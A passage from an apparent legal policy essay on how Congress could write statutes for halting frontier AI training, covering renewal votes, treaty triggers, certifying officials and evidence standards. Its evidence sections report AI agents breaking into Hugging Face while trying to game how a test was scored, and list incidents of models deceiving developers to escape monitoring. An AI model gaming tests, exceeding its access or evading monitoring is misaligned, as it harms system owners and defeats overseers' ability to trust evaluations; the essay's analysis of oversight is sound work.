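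The main problem for a halt is that the required majority rises with time, whether or not the danger falls. Ackerman had in mind a sudden attack, after which fear is greatest at the start and the government gradually learns how large the threat is. The danger from AI could grow during a halt, for instance if developers abroad kept training or if safety research went badly. Under his plan, 81 of 400 members could then end the halt when it was most needed. The last few members needed to reach the majority could also demand unrelated favors in exchange for their votes.

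Rising majorities would also weaken an international agreement. If other governments knew that the American halt needed 51 percent support in March and 80 percent by September, they would expect it to end in September and might start preparing in the summer to train again.

### What Congress could copy

*Chadha* bars Congress from copying the Canadian rule that either house can end an emergency by its own vote. The closest lawful substitute is a halt that lapses unless Congress renews it by joint resolution. The President would have to sign the renewal, a step that neither Canada nor South Africa requires.

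A statute also could not reliably require rising majorities for renewal. The Constitution lets each house pass most bills by a simple majority, so a later Congress could continue the halt by ordinary law, whatever percentage the earlier statute required. At 80 percent, a renewal would need 348 representatives and 80 senators, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Ackerman himself opposed a similar requirement in 1995, when he and 16 other law professors published an open letter arguing that the Constitution did not allow a House rule requiring three-fifths of members voting to approve an increase in income tax rates. A lawsuit over the rule failed in 1997 without settling the question, partly because a simple majority of the House could waive the rule.

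The Senate could approximate the South African version with the filibuster. The statute could exempt the first renewal, so that 51 senators could pass it, and leave later renewals under the normal rules, which require 60. This would be lawful because it uses the Senate's existing practice and the Senate could change it at any time. It would have no effect in the House. It is probably a bad idea for a halt that carries out an agreement, since 41 senators could end American participation at the second renewal, but it is easier to defend for a halt based on one official's view of a risk.

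Congress could easily copy and improve the deadline for giving reasons. Canada's Act does not state what happens if a minister misses the deadline, but an American statute could provide that a halt lapses if the certifying official has not sent Congress the written reasons within seven calendar days. The official could not avoid this rule by changing procedures. Congress could also adopt the rule that 20 members can force a vote, but either house could suspend it, as the House did with the tariff emergencies in 2025.

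Court review after a halt has ended would need more care, because American federal courts generally cannot hear moot cases, though Canadian judges can choose to. The American courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur, and a company that expected another halt might qualify. It would be safer to let a company sue for one dollar in nominal damages if a halt was unlawful. The US Supreme Court held in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) that a claim for nominal damages can prevent a case from becoming moot after the challenged conduct has stopped. The Canadian Act compensates people for losses they suffer under it, but paying AI companies for every lost week of training could cost billions and discourage officials from calling a justified halt.

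The compulsory inquiry is the easiest device to copy and perhaps the most useful. In Canada, cabinet chooses who will judge its conduct, and only concern for its reputation stops it from choosing a friend. Congress could avoid this by following the model of the September 11 commission, for which the President picked the chair and congressional leaders of both parties picked the other nine members. An inquiry into a halt should have the power to demand documents from the government and the halted companies. If a halt lasts more than six months, the inquiry should start while it is still in force. Canada's deadline for an inquiry runs only from the end of the emergency, so under that rule a government that kept renewing a halt would never face one.

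## Halts that depend on what other countries do

Emergencies in Canada and South Africa begin and end with domestic decisions. A halt that carries out an international agreement can also begin or end because a foreign government acts, such as by calling for the halt or cheating on it. Congress wrote a clause of this kind in 1992, when it passed a law that would ban American nuclear tests from late 1996 until another country tested a weapon.

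### The nuclear test law of 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in October 1990 and France in April 1992, and many members of Congress wanted the United States to pause too. On October 2, 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed Public Law 102-377. Section 507 of the law banned tests until July 1, 1993, then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996 under certain conditions, mostly to check that warheads were safe. After September 30, 1996, it banned underground tests unless another country tested (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The United States conducted none of the 15 tests because President Clinton extended the pause in 1993.

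The third stage is still in the U.S. Code, under *Testing of nuclear weapons*. If a foreign state tests after the 1996 date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted" at that time. India tested on May 11, 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. On the plain wording, India's first explosion ended the American ban at once, without certification by any official and regardless of whether India was a rival of the United States. The clause does not restore the ban when foreign testing stops.

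A lawyer could argue that the ban is still in force because Congress kept it when it rewrote the section in 2013 and when it later moved the section to another title of the Code. On this view, Congress would not re-enact a lapsed ban unless it meant to start afresh. But the clause still counts foreign tests from 1996 onward, and North Korea tested a month after the 2013 rewrite. Moving a provision within the Code also does not normally change its meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* calls the American moratorium "voluntary", which fits the view that the ban has lapsed. This is weak evidence, because the word may mean only that no treaty requires the moratorium.

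So the ban probably lapsed in 1998, but the statute still states it in the present tense. In 1810, President Madison at least told importers by proclamation the date from which the old ban would apply. A halted AI company would also need to know the relevant date, because a mistake about whether the halt had ended could lead to prison.

#### Why testing did not resume

After the legal ban ended, the U.S. government could have resumed testing but chose not to. It had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, 1996, although the Senate has never approved it. Since 1993, it had also been developing ways to check its warheads without exploding them. Officials reportedly discussed a test in 2020, but none took place. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), Moniz, a former energy secretary who supports the moratorium, credits the 1992 law with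 prompting other countries to stop and notes that only North Korea has tested since 1998. Other countries had their own reasons to stop, but the record shows that a foreign breach need not restart a race.

An AI halt would be less likely than the nuclear testing halt to continue once it was no longer legally binding. The government carried out the nuclear tests itself, whereas competing companies carry out AI training runs. If a foreign breach lifted the restriction on all the companies at once, each would expect the others to restart and would have little reason to wait.

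Breaches would also be harder to confirm. Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run looks from outside much like other work in a data center. Under a clause copied from the 1992 law, a company could restart because of a rumor about a foreign run and then, if prosecuted, argue that the rumor was true. To decide whether the halt was still in force, the court would have to rely on intelligence that the government might refuse to disclose. A halt statute should therefore keep the halt in force until an American official publishes a finding that a serious breach has occurred. It should also define "serious", so that one small run in a country far behind the frontier does not end the halt for everyone.

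### Snapback sanctions on Iran

The 1992 law let a foreign act end a restriction. United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231 let a foreign complaint bring one back. The Council adopted it in July 2015 to support a nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, known as the JCPOA. The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran, but any state in the deal could revive them through a procedure called snapback. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2020), a think tank that favored using it, sets out the steps:

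1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notice, the old sanctions return.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. This normally makes it hard to impose sanctions on a permanent member's ally. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto cannot block their return.

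| | Ordinary vote | Snapback vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The resolution would | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| If a permanent member vetoes it | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| If it gets only eight votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia could veto new sanctions on Iran but not the return of the old ones, because the default outcome had changed even though the voting rules had not.

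#### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025, less than two months before their power to do so was due to expire on October 18. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes and failed without a veto. A proposal by Russia and China for a six-month delay also failed a week later.

The UN sanctions on Iran returned at 8 p.m. on September 27 in New York, which was midnight GMT on September 28. A United Nations briefing gives the date as September 27, while the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives September 28. A halt statute should specify the hour and time zone, because penalties could be as high as $10 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act.

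UN sanctions on Iran came back after three governments stated that they believed Iran had failed to meet its obligations and 30 days passed. The Security Council did not itself determine that Iran had failed, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) says the sanctions followed such a determination. The dispute over validity was therefore mostly about procedure. A document circulated by the United Nations (2025) argues that a state had to refer its complaint to the other members of the deal before going to the Council. In a letter summarized in a United Nations (2025) report, the three governments said they had started that process in January 2020. Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, and no court had the power to settle the matter for everyone.

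An earlier dispute concerned who could give notice. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but two years later tried to start snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the Security Council resolution listed it by name and so gave it a right that leaving could not remove. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by letting only current parties give notice.

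#### One party or all of them

Snapback would be most useful after the parties to an AI agreement had lifted a halt. If restarting the halt required everyone's consent, a government whose companies were doing well could block it. Under snapback, one party's notice would be enough, so a party that discovered a danger could restart the halt without persuading the others.

Suppose the United States and China are the only parties. Each has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a real danger and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and they judge independently.

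| Rule | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a halt if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both must agree | 64 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Either can start it | 96 percent | 9.75 percent |

If a missed danger does nineteen times as much harm as a needless halt, as assumed earlier, the second rule is better whenever the chance of real danger is above about 1.5 percent. But a government might also call a halt because its rival is in the middle of an important training run. Such halts would push the false-alarm rate well above 5 percent. Requiring the party that calls a halt to stop first and submit to inspection would discourage this.

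### International decisions in American courts

A decision by foreign governments or an international body does not automatically become American law. Congress dealt with this for UN sanctions in the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which says the President "may" restrict economic relations and communications with a country when the Security Council calls on members to apply sanctions against it. The President therefore decides whether to act. The Act is aimed at dealings with foreign countries, so it is a poor basis for stopping an American company's training run in Texas. In 1945, Congress could also assume that the United States would be able to veto any sanctions it disliked, an assumption that no longer holds under snapback.

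#### *Medellín v. Texas*

A treaty alone may not be enough either. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. In 2004, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell him and 50 other Mexicans about their right to contact their consulate, and that their convictions needed review. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), six U.S. Supreme Court Justices agreed that Texas did not have to comply.

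Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice. In Medellín v. Texas, the Supreme Court read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as a rule for judges to apply immediately. A treaty becomes domestic law only if its terms show that the President and Senate meant it to, or if Congress passes a law to carry it out. If neither condition is met, the President cannot make the treaty domestic law by memorandum. Most drafts of an AI agreement would contain similar promises by each party to prohibit certain training. Without a statute, a President who wanted to keep that promise would have little law to enforce against a company that refused to stop.

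*Medellín* also shows that Congress can pass the statute in advance. Roberts cited a law that requires American courts to enforce certain international arbitration awards as they would a state court's final judgment. That law covers awards that have not yet been made, from tribunals that no American official controls. But it concerns payments between the parties to a dispute, so it only partly supports letting an international body stop a whole industry.

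#### The methyl bromide case

The closest case concerns the pesticide methyl bromide. In 1990, Congress wrote the terms of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, into the Clean Air Act. The Protocol banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" on which its members agreed. In March 2004, the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced, and said that countries should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production, and an environmental group sued because the country apparently had large stocks already.

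In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group, holding that the treaty members' later decisions were political commitments and not "law" under the Clean Air Act. Judge Raymond Randolph asked readers to suppose that the Senate approved a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and that the countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody, he reasoned, would think that American drivers had a new speed limit. He added that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because either Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or the treaty would have changed without the Senate's approval.

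The court avoided those questions by reading the statute narrowly, so it did not decide what Congress could do with clearer wording. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was limited. The ruling still matters for AI because challenges under both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would go to federal courts in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's rulings are binding.

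The Clean Air Act ties American law to decisions abroad in two other ways. Its definition of the Protocol includes "adjustments", which members can adopt without a new treaty, so some future changes enter American law automatically. This keeps the law current but makes it more open to a constitutional challenge. For the methyl bromide phaseout, Congress instead told the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. Fixing the date avoids that risk, but the schedule can go out of date.

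Neither case rules out contingent legislation like that of 1810. The members' decision on methyl bromide set tonnages and conditions, which is much closer to writing the rule. The delegation objection to an AI halt is therefore fairly weak if the parties can only trigger the halt, but much stronger if they can also change what it prohibits.

### Automatic effect or an official's confirmation

A statute could make the halt begin as soon as the parties call it. Other governments would like this because no American official could delay the halt. But companies would have to work out for themselves whether the parties had validly called it. In a dispute like that of September 2025, a company could cite the governments that rejected the notice and keep training until a court ruled.

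If an official has to confirm the call first, the public gets a published date and courts get a document they can review. But the official may refuse, as the President can under the UN Participation Act.

Congress could reduce that risk by limiting what the official may consider. The official would check only whether the notice came from a current party, whether the agreement bound the United States that day, and whether the required time had passed. If all three were true, the official would have to certify within five days and could not reconsider whether AI was dangerous enough to justify a halt. Courts can order an official to perform a duty this definite.

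The statute would still be easier to defend if the United States kept some final control, because the Supreme Court relied heavily on the FCC's power to overrule its nonprofit in *Consumers' Research*. The statute could let the President block the halt by sending Congress a signed objection, with reasons, before the five days ended. If the President did nothing, the halt would begin, which is the same default as in snapback. A President who wanted to break the agreement would therefore have to do so openly.

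### What a draft AI agreement would require

Few people have written out what an AI halt agreement might contain. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

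An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run it day to day.

| Provision | What American law would need |
| --- | --- |
| No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and no further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> | A ban at a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold or less |
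| No run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | A licensing system, with access for foreign inspectors |
| Every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a declared facility within 120 days | Powers to find, inspect and move chips, and perhaps money to compensate owners |
| Penalties for research that would advance AI toward superintelligence | New offenses, which would face free-speech challenges |

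#### Activation

The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, without the parties having to call for it later. The trigger in the American statute could therefore be the agreement's entry into force for the United States, which would be very easy to confirm. The 120-day deadline for chips would be harder to meet. It leaves little time to find and consolidate clusters that cost only about $500,000 each in 2025, and no time to pass a law first. Congress would therefore have to write the inspection powers in advance as well, because a statute that only banned large training runs would carry out only part of the agreement.

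The approval rule raises a harder constitutional problem than the halt itself. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's run even if it were well below the banned level, and the company would have no obvious way to appeal. A foreign official would then be deciding an individual case, whereas the halt applies a rule Congress wrote when a triggering event occurs. Letting an American agency make the final decision after receiving the inspector's objection would be safer, but China would probably want the same right for its own agency, and each side would then have less assurance about the other.

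If delay would create a security risk, the director-general could change the computing threshold immediately, but the change could last no more than 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. American agencies usually take months to change a regulation, so an urgent change could expire before the United States had applied it. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent officials from matching a lower threshold, because it lets them raise the threshold but not lower it. A halt statute could let an official adopt a lower threshold within three days, down to a minimum set by Congress, and have it lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved the change.

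Scher and colleagues cite the changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for making private companies comply. The Act is a good precedent for the original ban, but the methyl bromide case, which arose under it, is a warning about later decisions.

#### Duration

The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They think a five-year pause would be better than none but might be too short. One possible condition for lifting the agreement is a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

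That fits badly with 90-day terms. A ten-year halt would need 40 renewals, and if each had a 95 percent chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be

0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 13 percent.

No government would stop its own companies for a decade in return for a halt that is likely to lapse before then. If the first period were 180 days and Congress then voted every two years, it would need to pass only five resolutions, and the chance of the halt lasting the decade would rise to about 77 percent. That figure assumes the votes are independent, whereas a Congress that supported the halt once would probably do so again, but fewer votes would still mean fewer opportunities for an accidental lapse. Short terms make sense when one official has judged a model dangerous, but longer terms are reasonable when other countries are also observing the halt under inspection.

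#### Breach and withdrawal

When a party breaks the agreement, the Executive Council could require more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions, but it would not release the other parties from the halt. This is the opposite of the 1992 test law, and it makes sense if several open projects would be even more dangerous than one secret one. But the Council needs consensus, so China or the United States could block action over its own breach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Congress is unlikely to keep American companies halted for long after a major Chinese breach, even if the agreement requires it.

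Their draft also addresses the risk that a country builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. It would let the Council limit chip production, so that a country that withdrew would need longer to develop superintelligence. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea withdrew from it in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

If the statute ended the halt on the day the United States withdrew from the agreement, the President could end the halt alone. Presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, and President Trump left the Iran deal by announcing it. If the halt had no link to the agreement, American companies might remain bound after everyone else had restarted. The statute could instead keep the halt in force for 90 days after either the United States or China withdrew, and guarantee a vote in Congress during that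 time on whether to continue it.

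## Who should certify the trigger, and on what evidence

When treaty parties call a halt, the certifying official has only a few facts to check. A trigger based on danger is harder to certify, because someone has to judge an uncertain risk within days while a company with billions of dollars at stake disputes the evidence. Since June 2026, Congress has had no reliable way to give that job to experts whom the President cannot fire, though many people would like them to have it.

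### Independent boards after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has given many technical decisions to commissions whose members the President could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without claiming any such cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC members. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, and that the President must be able to remove its leaders at will.

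A board that ordered AI companies to stop training would clearly fall under that rule. The Court did not decide whether the rule covers bodies that exercise no executive power, or the Federal Reserve, which follows a tradition going back to the national banks of the early republic. A new AI board would have no such tradition to rely on. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep an injunction that protects a Federal Reserve governor while her case continues.

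Congress can still make a board harder for a President to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. Suppose a halt board has five seats, neither party may hold more than three, and certification takes four votes. A President who wants a halt then needs at least one vote from the other party, and firing that party's members does not help, because the remaining members are too few to certify. But a President who opposes a halt can prevent it by firing any two members. The four-vote rule therefore guards against needless halts but makes it more likely that a real danger won't trigger one.

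Five board members who disagree in public are still harder to bully than one person, and a written dissent would help a court find the weak points in a certification. But a board is slow, and it has lost the independence that was the main reason to accept the delay.

### A watchdog that answers to Congress

A drafter might look instead to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years, and the President cannot remove him. Congress gave him the central role in a trigger law once before. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum budget deficit for each year until 1991, and a forecast too far above the maximum started a sequence of automatic spending cuts:

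1. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and calculated the necessary cuts.
2. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions to the President.
3. The President had to order the cuts in that report.
4. The cuts took effect unless Congress first reduced spending by law.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven U.S. Supreme Court Justices found it unconstitutional for the Comptroller General to decide the contents of an order that the President signed but could not change. Five of them reasoned that Congress may not give the execution of a law to an officer it can remove, and that it could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes as loose as "inefficiency".

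A halt that began whenever the GAO reported a danger would fail for the same reason. The GAO may still investigate and publish, because *Slaughter* accepts that Congress can have independent agencies to help with its own work. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on the market for AI auditors, and the GAO could also house the review staff suggested earlier for a dormant statute. An independent body can therefore publish a warning, as long as an official the President can fire decides whether to act on it.

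### The President or a cabinet secretary

The President can act within an hour, sees all the intelligence and can call the other governments involved. Voters would also know whom to blame for the decision. He can already fire a secretary who refuses to certify, so naming him in the statute would arguably just make explicit the control he already has.

If the President certified the trigger, almost nobody could test his evidence. In 1992, Massachusetts challenged the census figures that had cost it a seat in the House of Representatives. According to LexPlug's *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, a case summary, the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the law that governs review of agencies, so a court could not ask whether he had abused his discretion. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and decide what a statute authorizes, as they did with the emergency tariffs,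 but they rarely examine the evidence for a presidential finding. *Constraining the Statutory President* gives the example of *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned Trump's restrictions on entry to the United States. The Court checked that he had found the entry of certain foreigners "detrimental to the interests of the United States", as the law required, but not whether the evidence made that finding reasonable.

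A natural compromise would have a secretary investigate and the President sign the certification, but courts probably could not review either step. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over closing a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, the Secretary of Defense proposed a list of bases, an independent commission reviewed it, and the President approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the reports of the Secretary and the commission were not "final agency actions" because the decision belonged to the President. LexPlug's *Dalton v. Specter* explains that his approval was also unreviewable because the statute did not limit his reasons for approving or rejecting the list. A halted company in that position could have no case even if it showed that the secretary's report was full of errors.

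If Congress wants the President to certify, the statute should say expressly that courts may review his finding as they would an agency's. If a secretary certifies and the President may only object, as suggested earlier for treaty halts, the statute should say that the secretary's certification is final agency action. Otherwise, the government could argue that the President's silence was the real decision.

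The best argument for having a secretary certify the trigger alone is that the secretary has to compile a record and give reasons that a judge can check. The weakness is that the President could pressure the secretary, although a dismissal would at least be public. In 1981, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that a President's private prodding could influence an agency in ways courts could not police.

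Court review protects companies better than it protects everyone else. A company that has to stop training can sue, but people who fear a catastrophe would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Even if they could, a court can usually order an official to decide by a legal deadline but not what to decide. An official worried mainly about lawsuits will therefore find it safer not to certify the trigger.

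### A technical institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. Its staff would understand a test result better than any other candidate on the list, including how little a single result may prove. They could decide within days of receiving the results.

CAISI could not make the final decision to certify the trigger under its present structure. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an official appointed by a department head cannot make final decisions unless a Senate-confirmed superior can review them. The same limit applies to the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Congress could require Senate confirmation for CAISI's head, but that person would then be a senior executive official whom the President could fire.

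It is less clear whether Congress can protect the testers from being fired. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may limit the removal of lower-ranking officials, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Court allowed such a limit in 1988 for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials, but *A President Unbound*, a commentary in the California Law Review, notes that the 1988 opinion relied on the precedent *Slaughter* overruled. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. If she is right, the President could have a scientist fired over an unwelcome test result.

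Making the institute the certifier might also damage the testing. Companies have reason to share unreleased models with testers who will help them find flaws, but they would share less if those testers could also shut them down.

### Courts and Congress

A federal judge can bind a private company, and the President cannot dismiss her, which makes a court a more attractive certifier than before *Slaughter*. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 provides a precedent. Under the Act, the President can set up a board of inquiry into a strike that threatens national health or safety, and the Attorney General can then ask a federal court to suspend the strike for up to 80 days. During the 1959 steel strike, the case went from the trial court to a Supreme Court ruling in less than three weeks.

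A judge can see from the evidence which mills a strike has closed, but she would find it much harder to decide whether a model that has harmed nobody is likely to cause harm. Judges also cannot start a case themselves, so if the Attorney General did not apply, there would be no halt. A court therefore protects against a needless halt but not against an administration that prefers to ignore a danger.

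Congress could certify a danger only by passing a law, because *Chadha* rules out anything less. A law would give the halt more legitimacy than an official's certification could, and it would end the argument about delegation. But passing it would take the time that a dormant statute is meant to save. Congress is better suited to deciding on renewal, when there are weeks to prepare.

### Dividing the work

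| Certifier | Speed | Expertise | Main source of pressure | Can a court test the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President | Hours | Borrowed from advisers | Elections, allies, foreign governments | Hardly at all |
| Cabinet secretary | Hours to days | Borrowed from staff | The President | Yes |
| CAISI | Days | High | The Secretary, the President and the companies it tests | Yes, once a superior has decided |
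| Board | Weeks | Depends on the members | The President | Yes |
| Court | Days to weeks | Low, with experts on each side | Little | Yes, on appeal |
| Congress | Weeks to months | Low | Lobbyists and party leaders | No, only constitutional claims |

Requiring two of these officials to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. The gain in accuracy may be small, because a secretary and an institute director who read the same test report will tend to make the same mistake. Two secretaries with different interests might check each other better. Commerce, for example, promotes American industry, a role Homeland Security doesn't share. But a disagreement between them would go to the President, who could settle it by replacing one of them.

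A better division is for the institute to report and the secretary to decide. The secretary could certify the trigger when the institute finds it hasn't been met, or refuse when the institute finds it has, but would have to explain the disagreement in writing. This leaves the decision with someone the President controls, as *Slaughter* requires, and makes it harder to ignore the experts quietly. A slow or understaffed institute could block a halt by not finishing its report, so the statute should also let the secretary act before the report is ready if the danger is urgent, but only for the first short term.

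### How strong the proof must be

The usual legal standards of proof range from a first impression to near certainty. The last column of the table roughly estimates what evidence could meet each standard for AI.

| Standard | What it demands | Where it appears | AI evidence that might meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary determination | An initial view of evidence that nobody has yet challenged | Provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act | One credible test result, an auditor's referral or an intelligence report |
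| Reasonable grounds | Facts that would lead a sensible person to hold the belief, even if it later proves wrong | Canada's Emergencies Act | A test result that a second team has reproduced, or an incident with full computer logs |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Ordinary civil trials | Several independent tests that agree, with a convincing account of how harm would follow |
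| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Lawsuits against auditors under the FRONTIER Act | Serious harm that has already happened, from a known cause that persists |

The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" is probably a standard close to reasonable grounds. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief that something has happened. An agency can suspend a contractor on that basis while it investigates. To ban the contractor for longer, generally up to three years, the agency needs a preponderance of the evidence. This two-step approach, which officials have used for decades, is a good model for a halt.

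Under the bill, someone seriously injured in an AI disaster could sue the auditor who had approved the model only for willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, the bill's highest standard. A Secretary who wants to shut down a company's main product would need far less proof.

A high standard also constrains an official less than it seems to, because a judge cannot decide the facts again under arbitrary-and-capricious review. If the official misjudges the evidence slightly, the judge will usually still uphold the decision.

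#### Confidence and risk

Drafters can easily confuse how sure an official must be with how large a risk justifies a halt. Suppose the Secretary thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an alarming test result is valid. If it is valid, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, and if it is not, the chance is 1 percent. The overall chance is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 12.4 percent.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. The Secretary could not certify under a statute that requires a catastrophe to be more likely than not, but could under one that requires it to be more likely than not that the risk is at least 10 percent. Both statutes use the preponderance standard, so the trigger should state the level of risk and the level of confidence separately. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly state either for the Secretary, although it directs auditors to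 consider the probability and magnitude of both benefits and risks.

#### When a halt restricts speech

The Constitution may require a stronger certification if a halt covers research as well as training. Mark and Scher argue that courts would treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning an order that stops speech before it happens. Such an order is lawful only if the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think model weights probably lack this protection, although the law on software and free speech remains unsettled. A certification might therefore be enough to stop a training run but not to block publication of a paper about it. Leaving publication out of the halt would be safer than raising the standard for the whole halt to the level publication requires.

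### What evidence about AI can prove

#### Incident reports

The bill in the US House of Representatives lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a catastrophic risk causes harm, a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Reports of such events are the strongest evidence available, because logs can show what happened. They are weaker evidence of what will happen next, and the companies that file them have a reason to make the events sound minor.

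Even a serious incident may not justify a halt. If thieves have copied a model's weights, stopping the developer's next training run will not recover the weights. The certifier should have to explain how the halt would reduce the danger, as well as how serious the incident was.

Deception counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The earliest warnings would therefore have to reach the Secretary through auditors or government testers.

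#### Capability evaluations

Evaluations can reveal a danger before anyone suffers harm, so they matter most for an early halt. They are better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that writes a working cyber weapon has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. An evaluation can therefore be stronger evidence for certifying the trigger than for rescinding the certification.

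A successful demonstration can still be disputed, as when Anthropic answered Amazon's findings about Fable 5 by pointing to weaker models. A test of Fable 5 alone could not settle that dispute, because the certifier needed results from the same test on other models, and on people working without AI, to know how much danger Fable 5 added.

METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored. When agents do this, their score is a poor measure of how well they perform the intended task, because it could be high from cheating or low despite a dangerous ability. The break-in was much better evidence of danger than any score would have been. Before relying on an evaluation, the certifier should therefore require the full logs and a second run by a different team.

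#### Auditors' findings

An auditor who works inside a company for months will see things that no outside test can reveal, but the company hires the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor may lose clients by reporting too many dangers and can lose its license by missing one. The bill lets the auditor keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This incentive is sensible, though it might lead auditors to list every conceivable danger to avoid blame later. An auditor's referral is enough for a preliminary determination, but the government should do its own tests before a longer order.

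#### Intelligence

Intelligence may be the only evidence of a secret foreign training run or the theft of a model, and it is also the hardest evidence for a company to challenge. The FRONTIER Act would give the company "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the hearing clause has no exception for classified material. A Secretary with an intercepted message would have to reveal it or leave it out of the case. A halt statute could instead require an unclassified summary for the company and let the judge and a lawyer with a security clearance read the original. Without such a rule, the government may withhold its best evidence and lose the case. Canada's government lost partly because it had blacked out the minutes of its meetings.

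### Measured thresholds and judgment

A measured threshold, such as a score on a fixed test, appears to avoid these arguments. The certifier only compares two numbers, companies can anticipate a halt, and a President has less room to punish an enemy. A threshold would also suit a treaty, because two rival governments may find it easier to trust a number than each other's judgment.

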